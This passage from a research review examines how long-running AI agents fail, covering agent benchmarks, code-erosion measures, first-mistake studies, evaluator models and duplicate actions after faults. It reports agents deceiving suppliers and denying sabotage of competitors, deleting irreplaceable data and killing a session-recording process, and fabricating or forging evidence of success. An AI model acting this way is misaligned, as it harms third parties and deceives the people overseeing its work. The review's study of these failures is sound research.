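Vending-Bench drops old messages without summarizing them, so it doesn't test compaction. To measure what compaction loses, researchers need to put a known instruction in the history, have a model summarize that history, and check whether the agent still follows the instruction. Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment with edited histories comes closer to this test.

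### Simulated drift

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much larger effects of long interaction on groups of agents that work together. In 847 simulated workflows, success on tasks fell from 87.3% to 50.6% once a system had drifted, and drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Rath modeled the behavior of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of testing real agents, and the simulation's settings determined which outputs counted as correct.

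Rath measures drift with an index that combines twelve quantities, such as the similarity of outputs over time, the order of tool calls and the agreement between agents. Rath then compares simulated systems that score below 0.70 (the drifted group) with those that score above 0.85. The drifted systems need about three times as much human intervention and have almost six times as many conflicts between agents. These differences follow partly from how Rath grouped the systems, because the index itself includes human intervention and agreement between agents.

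The proposed remedies have a similar problem. The most effective single remedy adds examples of the agents' early behavior to their prompts, and the index measures how far agents have moved from that behavior. Another remedy has a model summarize the last 100 interactions every 50 turns, which reduces simulated drift by 52%. A developer can't learn from this simulated result which instructions a real summary would lose.

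A test of goal drift would give a real agent one goal, expose it to sustained pressure toward a different one, and measure how many of its actions still serve the first. Rath's simulation doesn't do this. In one of Sonnet's vending runs, the agent went off course without anyone applying pressure. It blamed poor sales on its location, when it had failed to stock the machine properly, and began researching permits for a new site. This looks more like a wrong diagnosis than a change of goal, because the agent was still trying to make money.

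### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of the company's original benchmark. The agent now runs the machine for a year, and its score is the money in its bank account at the end. Suppliers may overcharge, change the terms of a deal or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. Andon Labs added these difficulties after running real vending machines with agents. The new version also gives the agent better tools for notes and reminders.

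A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs reports an output of 60 to 100 million tokens per run, which would be at least 10,000 tokens per message, so the figure probably includes text the model reads.

Scores have risen quickly. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. GPT-6 Astra now leads with $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (late September 2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5 averaged $11,182, plus or minus about $2,100, so the drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may be chance.

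The best agents apparently no longer collapse. In the original study, all the main models sharply reduced their daily tool use after about 120 days. Andon Labs writes that the top models now use their tools at a steady rate all year. The leaderboard doesn't list each model's worst run, but Astra's margin of $1,074 implies that none of its runs ended with nothing. A single such run would have made the margin at least $3,000, whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error.

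For these models, the score probably depends more on business skill than on coherence. There is still plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, and Astra makes about a quarter of that. We don't know how often people would reach the estimated amount.

Some of the newer agents broke agreements on purpose. Andon Labs found that all three models in its September tests deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Futurism reports that in an earlier version of the simulation where agents compete, Opus 4.6 sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later.

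Better memory wouldn't fix this. The agents pursued the assigned goal for a whole year, which is nearly the opposite of goal drift, and under their instructions only the final bank balance counted. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the score measures the wanted outcome $G$ but not whether the agent kept to the permitted actions $\mathcal{A}$. An agent that cheats a supplier can therefore outscore an honest one. These models may behave differently when they recognize a simulation, so it is uncertain how they would treat a real supplier.

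### Programs that agents have to extend

Code can cause trouble even if the agent starts each session fresh. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents write programs and then extend them as the requirements changed. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in all. (They call the stages checkpoints, but these aren't saved states for recovering from errors.)

At each stage, the agent gets a new specification and the files it produced earlier, but not the previous conversation or the earlier specifications. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, and the agent chooses the internal design. The agent can't see the tests, so it may never find out that it broke an old feature.

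One problem is to build a tool that searches source code. In the first stage, the tool only has to search Python files, by exact text or by regular expression (a pattern that describes text character by character). A sensible first design reads each file as a long string and runs the patterns over it. This design also works for the second stage, which adds JavaScript and C++.

The third stage requires searches based on code structure. A user should be able to enter a pattern like `$X == $X`, where `$X` stands for any single code element and has to be the same both times. The first design can represent only characters, not code elements. An agent might try the regular expression `(.+) == \1`, which correctly matches `x == x` but also matches part of `data == a_list`, because `data` ends with an `a` and `a_list` starts with one. A stricter expression would fix that case, but code can contain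 brackets nested to any depth, which ordinary regular expressions can't match. The tool needs a parser for each language to turn the text into a tree of code elements.

The agent now has to either reorganize the program around parsers or add parsers as another branch beside the string search. Adding a branch is less work now but makes more work later. The fourth stage adds more precise ways to select code and automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. The three new languages require nine new pieces of code if the program handles patterns, selections and fixes separately for each language, but only three if all the languages share one interface.

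Orlanski and colleagues reproduce part of one agent's fifth-stage solution. The function `find_matches_in_file()` had grown to 117 lines, with branches for every kind of rule in one loop.

### How many stages the agents solved

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, each in a coding tool such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. None of them solved a whole problem. They report three solve rates for each model, all as shares of the 196 stages:

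- The **strict** rate counts a stage only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier stages. GPT-5.5 had the highest, at 14.8%, or 29 stages.
- The **isolated** rate leaves out the tests from earlier stages. GPT-5.5 again had the highest, at 28.1%, or 55 stages.
- The **core** rate counts only tests of behavior that the specification states or shows. Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 67.3%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 66.8%.

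The strict rate is low partly because a single first-stage bug, such as mishandling one unusual input, makes every later stage fail too unless the agent fixes it. In ordinary work, someone would probably report the bug. The core rate is closer to what a user would notice on a first try, and by that measure the best agents succeed about two-thirds of the time.

In SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests in 55 stages, but in 26 of those the program failed a test from an earlier stage. Poor design could have caused these failures. So could lost information, because the agent no longer had the earlier specifications and had to infer the old requirements from the code. The benchmark doesn't fully separate these two causes. An agent could save the specifications in its working directory, which carries over between stages, but the standard prompt doesn't suggest this.

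As the problems went on, the core rate across the models fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the average cost of a stage rose 2.2-fold. However, later requirements may simply be harder. Researchers could test how much the agent's own code contributes by giving it the same late stage twice, once with its own program and once with a well-designed one. Orlanski and colleagues never replace the agent's code, because they want it to build on its early decisions.

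### Measuring erosion and verbosity

**Structural erosion** measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and so rises with every added branch. Orlanski and colleagues give each function $f$ a mass,

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)},$$

where $\text{CC}$ is the cyclomatic complexity and $\text{SLOC}$ the number of lines of source code. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

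Suppose a program has a 100-line main function with a complexity of 20, and ten small functions, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 4. The main function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.50. If the agent adds a feature inside the main function, bringing it to 144 lines and a complexity of 30, erosion rises to 360/560, or 0.64. If the agent instead writes the feature as three more small functions, erosion falls to 200/460, or 0.43.

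**Verbosity** is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns for wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that does both counts once.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In a problem called `forge`, Opus 4.7 started with a 38-line main function that used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth stage, the function had 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

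### Comparison with human-maintained code

Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same measures for 473 public Python repositories, from hobby projects to large frameworks, using up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each.

| | Agents | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Increase in verbosity per stage or commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
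| Increase in erosion per stage or commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The difference in levels is large and doesn't depend much on the kind of human project. Average erosion was 0.33 for projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 for those with at least 10,000. Only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program.

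The difference in growth rates is harder to interpret. A stage always adds a substantial feature to a small new program, while a commit may correct one line in a million-line program. This difference in work per step could explain part of the fivefold gap in the growth of erosion. Having programmers solve the same 36 problems under the same conditions would give a fairer comparison.

The repositories may also contain code written with AI. In 321 of them, Orlanski and colleagues could compare commits from before and after January 2024. Erosion rose by 0.014 within a typical repository, about half of what an agent adds in one stage.

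### Does cleaner code help?

Orlanski and colleagues tried to prevent these problems by prompting three GPT models to write better code. One prompt listed habits to avoid, such as duplication and unnecessary complexity, and the other required a written plan before any code.

The first prompt made the code much cleaner. With GPT-5.5, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the strict solve rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2% (from 29 stages to 18). The solve rate stayed at 11.2% with GPT-5.3 Codex and dropped slightly with GPT-5.4. Code quality still usually declined from stage to stage, though from a better starting point. The two prompts raised the cost per stage by 12.1% on average.

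Cleaner code thus didn't lead to more correct programs, at least over problems of three to eight stages. Erosion at one stage also had almost no correlation (−0.018) with the pass rate at the next. The number of lines was a better predictor, correlating at −0.21 with the next stage's pass rate and 0.50 with its cost.

This is a problem for the view that structural erosion explains why agents fail at later stages. Erosion may first make changes more expensive, since it had a weak positive correlation (0.17) with the cost of the next stage. It may take far more than eight changes for erosion to make a feature impractical to add. Real programs go through hundreds or thousands of changes, and a 240-line function is harder for people to read than for an agent. A developer using an agent for months should probably watch the cost of each change as well as the tests, because the tests can keep passing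 while each new feature takes more work.

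## Step-by-step studies of failed runs

A pass or fail score describes only the final result, so it can't distinguish an agent that chose a hopeless plan at the start from one that broke a working program with its last edit. It can also hide harm done during a run that passes. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the disk filled up while the agent was building a software project. The agent made room by deleting the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute.

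Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined this run and 2,517 others in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They worked from **trajectories**, which record every thought, action and observed result of a run in order. The runs covered bug fixing, command-line tasks (which they call computer use) and biological data analysis. They selected 1,423 runs for a benchmark called TRAVERSE, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a run.

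### How annotators mark the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if the agent commits to a decision that changes something, so reading a file never counts. The decision must also be wrong given the evidence available at the time, and it must lead away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people looked for the earliest such step in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two's agreement on the step had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

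The rule against hindsight can change the answer. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents. In one of them, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built the whole site in the wrong directory and saw no error message until step 23, when Git reported that it wasn't in a repository.

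Zhao and colleagues mark step 2 as the decisive error, meaning the one that determined the failure, judged from the whole run. But a successful change of directory also prints nothing, so an annotator who ignored everything after step 2 could reasonably call that step correct.

For *CodeTracer* (2026), a tool and dataset for tracing failures, annotators worked backwards from the failed test to the earliest decision that led to it. Wang and colleagues, who traced the Alex Turner run, also analyzed 95 other failed runs, looking for the earliest fault whose effects led to the failure.

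| Study | Step the annotators looked for | Who labeled it | Agreement on the step (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Earliest decision that was wrong on the evidence at the time | People | 0.73 |
| *CodeTracer* | Earliest decision in the chain leading to the failed test | People | 0.73 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Error that determined the outcome, in hindsight | Claude drafted, people decided | At least 0.94 |
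| Wang and colleagues | Earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure | Claude | Not measured |

Zhao and colleagues report high agreement between their two annotators, but this is less impressive because both started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6. They also measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

The studies also share data, so similar findings in them are not independent confirmation. About 71% of Zhao and colleagues' runs came from *CodeTracer*, and Rahman and colleagues took both runs and step labels from it. Rahman and colleagues checked those labels against their own rules, but the labels may still reflect some hindsight.

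Earlier work labeled failures more coarsely. Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, labels each run with the agent responsible and the decisive step. MAST, from the same year, sorts the failures of such teams into 14 kinds. Wang and colleagues found that a MAST label is a poor guide to where a failure began. The 44 runs they labeled "incorrect verification" had started to fail in five different ways, including wrong decisions, invented facts and garbled handoffs. A check that catches invented facts might not catch garbled handoffs.

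### When the first mistake happens

Failures start early in command-line tasks and question answering, but this holds less well for bug fixing. In Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, and the median run had 27 steps. Wang and colleagues found that the median fault entered 18% of the way through a run. In TRAVERSE's bug-fixing runs, the median first mistake came later, at step 14, and the median run with a mistake had 23 steps. Agents usually read a lot of code before they edit any, and reading can't count as a mistake.

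### How often agents recovered

Rahman and colleagues count an agent as having recovered if it solved the task despite a first mistake. The table sorts their 2,518 runs, and the approximate figures are derived from their other totals.

| | First mistake marked | No first mistake marked |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | about 800 |
| Task failed | about 780 | 588 |

Agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake. In 38.5% of the runs with a first mistake, the agent never acknowledged that anything was wrong, and in 72.6% it kept working without correcting the mistake. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of no recovery, no detection and continued work the "failure signature", which occurred in only 13.7% of the runs.

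Rahman and colleagues' main conclusion is that long runs fail because agents don't catch a single early mistake, but annotators found no such mistake in 43% of the failed runs (bottom right cell). Rahman and colleagues suggest that these failures built up gradually, though the annotators may also have missed a mistake, or the benchmark may have rejected a good solution. They also write that agents make no more mistakes on long tasks than on short ones, but they didn't compare the two.

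The overall recovery rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Agents recovered in 72% of bug-fixing runs but only 19% of command-line runs, and about three-quarters of the runs with a mistake were command-line runs. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate would have been about 45%.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. When an agent fixes a bug, a failing test can expose its mistake and a passing test can confirm the repair. Many command-line tasks have no such check. Surprisingly, within each kind of task, noticing the mistake had almost no effect on recovery. Bug-fixing agents recovered equally often whether or not they noticed, while command-line agents recovered in 18% of cases when they noticed and 16% when they didn't.

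This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. Hiding the test output from some bug-fixing agents would test this explanation directly. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that the harness doesn't affect recovery, although three of their four main harnesses ran on only one of the two kinds of tasks. Zhao and colleagues ran each combination of seven models and three harnesses on the same 89 tasks, and the harness made a large difference to success. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19% of the tasks with one harness and 40% with another.

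### How one mistake leads to others

In Rahman and colleagues' bug-fixing runs, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In command-line runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Errors were about 11 to 14 times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one, whereas the compounding-error formula assumes that errors are independent.

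Part of this clustering comes from differences between runs. More than half of the runs had no wrong steps, while others were full of them, so a wrong step is also a sign that the task is hard for the agent. Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of past errors by controlling the history, which isn't possible with records of ordinary runs.

To study the causes, Rahman and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort 6,967 mistakes into 78 types, grouped in ten families, and judge whether each mistake was new or resulted from an earlier one. Five of the families are shown here.

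| Family | Example | Share of all mistakes | Share that were fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | An invalid command | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | A strategy that can't reach the goal | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | A false assumption about the code | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | Assuming the wrong software version | 6.9% | 75% |
| Memory | Losing earlier information | 1.2% | 74% |

Invalid actions often result from an earlier mistake. An agent that wrongly assumes a library is installed may issue one failing command after another, and each counts as a mistake. Action errors made up 24% of first mistakes but 45% of all mistakes, while planning and reasoning errors made up 46% of first mistakes and 35% of all mistakes.

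Preventing bad actions would still help, because the action family is so large that it has more fresh mistakes than planning (about 1,100 versus about 770). These figures are approximate, because a second model agreed only moderately with Gemini on the families (0.66) and on which mistakes were fresh (0.64). Agreement on the exact type was just 0.30, so a ranking of the 78 types would mean little.

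The bug-fixing and command-line runs averaged about 30 steps, so the agent could probably still see most of its history. Memory problems are more likely in runs that last for days and go through repeated compaction, so the low share for memory doesn't show that forgetting is rare in long work.

### What agents do once a run is lost

Zhao and colleagues also marked two later points in each failed run. **Lock-in** is the point after which the agent never recovers, and the first visible sign is the first output that reveals the error. The medians were step 12 for lock-in and step 16 for the first sign, compared with step 7 for the decisive error. Half of the runs locked in within one step of the decisive error, but about a fifth stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. (The median gap needn't equal the gap between the medians.)

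Recovery may still be possible after lock-in. In the website run, lock-in came at step 6, but an agent that understood the Git error at step 23 could presumably have moved its files into the repository.

In 58% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common of these errors, at 31%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. One agent received the message `sudo: not found`, which means a program for gaining administrator rights isn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and set up a shared directory in the wrong place. Its final check listed `root`, the administrator account, as the directory's owner, so the agent apparently had full rights all along. Lack of knowledge or skill caused 33% of the failures, and outside obstacles caused 9%.

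Most agents kept going after lock-in:

| Main behavior after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs checks that can't change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

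Errors were also common in successful runs, 71% of which recovered from at least one. A successful recovery took a median of five steps, while a failed attempt took 12. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend capping recovery attempts, but a cap of five steps would cut off nearly half of the successful recoveries. It might be better to make the agent reconsider its diagnosis when it reaches the limit.

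*CodeTracer*'s results also suggest that extra steps eventually stop helping. GPT-5 solved 39% of its tasks within ten steps and 47% within 40, but allowing it 150 or more steps did not raise that figure. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than four percentage points after step 40.

Zhao and colleagues found that 92% of successful runs responded to an error signal, compared with 37% of failed runs before lock-in. The comparison isn't quite fair, because lock-in often came before the first visible signal, so many failed runs had nothing to respond to in that period.

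Fabrication appeared in 26% of failed runs, including those where it wasn't the main behavior. It usually began at or after lock-in, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it results from failure rather than causing it. But an agent that starts inventing evidence has usually stopped trying to repair the problem, so by definition lock-in has occurred by that step. The timing therefore can't show whether the run was already beyond recovery when the fabrication began.

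These studies leave out many runs that would matter to someone using an agent overnight. Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 of 5,040 planned runs that ended abnormally or never finished, mostly because of infrastructure or harness problems. *CodeTracer* dropped 1,425 runs that timed out. Nearly all the bug-fixing and command-line results also come from 2025 models, and newer models may recover more often.

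### Solved runs that caused damage

Rahman and colleagues checked every run, including the solved ones, for unsafe actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 65 such actions, mostly overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. It classified all of them as unnecessary for the task and 75% as irreversible. One agent deleted the software packages installed in its environment, and another killed the process that was recording its session.

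Two models judged the runs. One found an irreversible, destructive action in three solved runs and the other in 14, or roughly 0.3% and 1.2% of all solved runs. At these rates, an agent that does hundreds of jobs a month would destroy something at least every few months. The rate may be different at work, where the agent has other permissions and can destroy other things.

More than half of the unsafe actions were in steps that annotators had labeled correct. The labels are based on progress on the task, and an agent may delete somebody else's data without slowing the task down. Finding the first mistake therefore doesn't replace checking whether the agent stayed within its permissions.

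Some agents also faked their results. They wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic check.

### Evidence that agents didn't use

Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs came almost entirely from Who&When, and most were short. In 68 of them (72%), something in the record contradicted the agent's error before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of these runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

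An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Often the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. The selection of runs exaggerates this pattern, because runs in which an agent used the evidence to correct its error would probably have succeeded and been left out. Failed runs therefore often contain usable evidence, but these figures can't be used to estimate how often agents in general ignore it.

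Wang and colleagues also had Claude judge which controls could have detected each fault and reached the affected part of the system. A run can appear in several rows of the middle column, but it has only one most direct control.

| Control | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator that reads the unused evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Goal, limits and acceptance criteria fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
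| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |
| Checkpoint | 1 | 0 |

An **evaluator** is a separate agent or model that judges another agent's work. Checkpoints score low partly because they can't detect faults. In 35 runs, restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough if something else had caught the fault. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

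Nobody reran the tasks with these controls, and no person checked Claude's labels, so the table is best read as a list of controls to test. An evaluator with access to the evidence may still overlook it, as the agent did.

### Answers that no agent produced

Wang and colleagues also searched the text of all 184 Who&When runs, which didn't depend on Claude's labels. They found a crash in 26 of the 58 runs by Magentic-One, a system in which a lead agent directs several others. In these runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the lead agent, which ended the loop. In 25 of the 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

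Who&When attributes 21 of the 25 failures to an agent other than the lead agent, most often the one that browses the web. A method for finding the responsible agent could therefore score well by attributing a crash to the web-browsing agent when that agent did not cause it. Developers can avoid this error by having the harness record why each run ended and leave the answer blank after a crash.

### Can another model find the mistake?

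People can't read every trajectory, so Rahman and colleagues tested six models as evaluators on TRAVERSE. The first three columns give the share of runs with a mistake in which the model chose exactly the right step. The last two show whether the model could tell that a bug-fixing run contained a mistake.

| Evaluator | Bug fixing | Command line | Science | Mistaken runs it flagged | Flagged runs that had a mistake |
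|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 30% | 58% | 71% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 32% | 50% | 62% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 25% | 39% | 32% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 32% | 63% | 82% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 28% | 37% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19% | 23% | 53% | 74% | 58% |

No evaluator found the first mistake in more than a third of the bug-fixing or command-line runs. They were often close, and GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in about half of the runs. People also disagree about the exact step, so no evaluator could be expected to reach 100%.

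Rahman and colleagues write that detecting a failed run is much easier than locating the mistake, but their best detection scores are only two points higher than an evaluator would get by flagging every run. The best F1 scores, which combine the last two columns, were 70% for bug fixing and 88% for command-line tasks. Flagging every run would score 68% and 86%, because so many of the runs contain mistakes. GPT-5.5 caught most of the bug-fixing runs that contained mistakes, but it also flagged about 55% of the correct ones.

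Catching a mistake during a run is even harder. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of each run and asked whether the run had already locked in. The model identified 29% of the runs that had when it knew the task's requirements, compared with 18% when it knew only the task's name. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in, so a harness that relied on this monitor would usually intervene too late.

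Organizing a run's log better can make the wrong steps easier to find. *CodeTracer* turns a log into a tree that separates steps that changed something from steps that only looked at something. With this tree and a procedure for searching it, GPT-5's F1 score for identifying the wrong steps rose from 19% to 48%.

Rahman and colleagues instead trained a small model, Scout, which has 4 billion parameters. It first learned from written explanations of 1,904 labeled runs and then practiced labeling steps itself. For a run with mistakes, its reward was

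$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,V,$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps it labels correct, $R_i$ is the share of wrong steps it labels wrong, and $V$ is 1 if it correctly says that the run contains a mistake and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two shares matters because most steps are correct. A model that calls every step correct has $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0$, which would earn 0.5 if the reward averaged them but earns nothing here.

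Scout was better than the larger models at locating the first mistake in a run, including in scientific runs, which it wasn't trained on. In their survey, Chen and colleagues warn that training signals and evaluations may share the same assumptions about what counts as progress. That concern applies here because Scout's training and test data were labeled using the same rules.

Task success is a more independent test. Rahman and colleagues had Scout choose the best of several completed runs for each task.

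| Benchmark | Single run | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (science) | 50.1% | – | 53.2% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is large but amounts to only seven or eight of 89 tasks. Rahman and colleagues describe removing overlap between the training and test data for the localization test, but not for Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, the single-run figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, but Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% in a single run, so choosing with Scout beat the best single agent by just 1.2 points.

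This method also requires several complete runs of the same task, each in its own copy of the environment. That works for a code change, where a developer can discard the rejected versions. An agent that sends emails or makes payments can't do the whole job five times and let an evaluator pick the best attempt.

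## Tests of restarts, rollback and recovery

If the server crashes after the onboarding agent sends a new employee the welcome packet but before ADK stores `WELCOME_SENT`, the database still lists the step as `START`. When the agent resumes, it sends the packet again. Storing the step first doesn't solve the problem, because if the server then crashes before the email goes out, the agent resumes and waits for a signature on documents the employee never received. A second welcome email is only a nuisance, but the same kind of crash can make an agent pay an invoice twice.

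The usual remedy is an **idempotency key**, a label that the sender attaches to a request. The service records the key of each request it carries out. If another request arrives with a recorded key, the service returns the original result without repeating the action, so an agent that is unsure whether a request succeeded can safely resend it with the same key.

This works only if both attempts carry the same key. A developer might compute the key from the email's recipient and text, but the model may word the email differently after the crash. If "Welcome to the team, Sam" becomes "Hi Sam, welcome aboard", the key changes and the service sends both. Wang and colleagues contrast this with conventional software, where a retry normally repeats the same request. Keys based on content can also block emails that should be sent. If the agent is supposed to send two identical reminders a week apart,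 the service ignores the second.

A key based on the workflow step avoids both problems:

```python
key = f"{onboarding_id}:welcome_packet:1"
send_email(to=address, body=text, idempotency_key=key)
```

Here the developer assigns `onboarding_id` before the agent starts, so the key doesn't depend on anything the model writes. The number at the end lets the developer send another packet on purpose. The email service still has to support keys, and many services don't.

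### How often agents repeat an action

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicate an effect when a request goes wrong. Li built LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for billing, email, support tickets, social media, databases and software deployment. Agents did ordinary jobs, such as charging customers for an invoice and notifying the finance team, while Li injected faults into individual requests. A ledger recorded every effect, including those an agent later reversed. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models, three production harnesses and a minimal agent loop.

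When the service carried out a request but its reply got lost, the six strongest models duplicated the effect in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked what had happened before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. But the strong models duplicated 56% of requests that timed out and took effect 90 seconds later, and 74% of requests that the network delivered twice.

If an email request times out, an agent that checks the sent folder will find nothing whether the email was lost or is still on its way. The agent has to resend a lost email to finish the job, but resending creates a duplicate if the first email was only delayed. Li proves that no policy based on checking alone can avoid this problem unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take.

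Waiting before checking helps when the delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking prevented duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes instead of three. With keys available for every request, the duplicate rate was 8% and the average run took less than a minute.

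Li also tested adding a guard to the harness. The guard checks before retrying, attaches keys where the service accepts them, and blocks repeats it can't check. The table gives the percentage of runs with a duplicate, for four models combined. In the original services, only billing and one social platform accept keys.

| Fault | Original services | Original services with guard | Keys accepted everywhere | Keys everywhere with guard |
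|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request succeeds, reply lost | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Request succeeds, service reports an error | 21 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Half of a batch succeeds | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Request takes effect late | 61 | 68 | 9 | 7 |
| Network delivers request twice | 74 | 74 | 7 | 0 |

Agents used keys in 98% of the runs where every service accepted them. For late requests, the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry, for example by adding `-retry1`. A harness that creates the key from the workflow step would prevent both mistakes.

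### How much the model, harness and service matter

Li divided the explained variation in duplicates among the parts of the system. For faults that a check can resolve, the model accounted for 53% and the service's rules, such as whether it accepts keys, for 30%. For late or repeated requests, the service's rules accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. A separate comparison of harnesses attributed 3% and 0% to the harness, respectively. Li added this analysis after registering the study's plan, but the duplicate rates show the same pattern.

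The harness's settings can still matter despite its small share. Li gave all the harnesses the same services and instructions and started every run fresh, which removed many of the usual differences between harnesses. In another test, Li had the software retry failed requests automatically before the model saw the error, as many client libraries do, and the proportion of runs that did everything exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

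The guard also made one strong model, GPT-6 Sol, worse at handling late requests. When notified that the guard would check before any retry, the model asked the human operator for help in 3% of runs instead of 12%. Its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71% because the guard couldn't detect late requests either. Similarly, the strong models made fewer duplicates when a service offered no way to check (13%) than when it did (28% to 31%), since without a check they usually asked the operator. The simulated operator answered truthfully after 15 minutes, which real operators may not do.

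A user would have had trouble finding the duplicates, because agents reported the job as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate. Duplicates may be more common in ordinary use, because every task in the test told the agent to perform each action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve.

These rates apply only to runs in which a fault occurs. If one request in a thousand takes effect late and the agent duplicates half of those, it will make one duplicate per 2,000 requests on average. A developer can probably accept that for support tickets, but not for large payments.

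### Recovering from a fault

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, separate an agent's ability to do a task from its ability to recover when something goes wrong. (The agents don't have to undo anything, despite the benchmark's name.) Each trial consists of two runs of the same workflow with the same random seed, one without a fault and one with. If $C_i$ is 1 when the normal run of trial $i$ succeeds and $F_i$ is 1 when the faulted run succeeds, the recovery rate is

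$$\text{CRSR} = \frac{\sum_i C_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i}.$$

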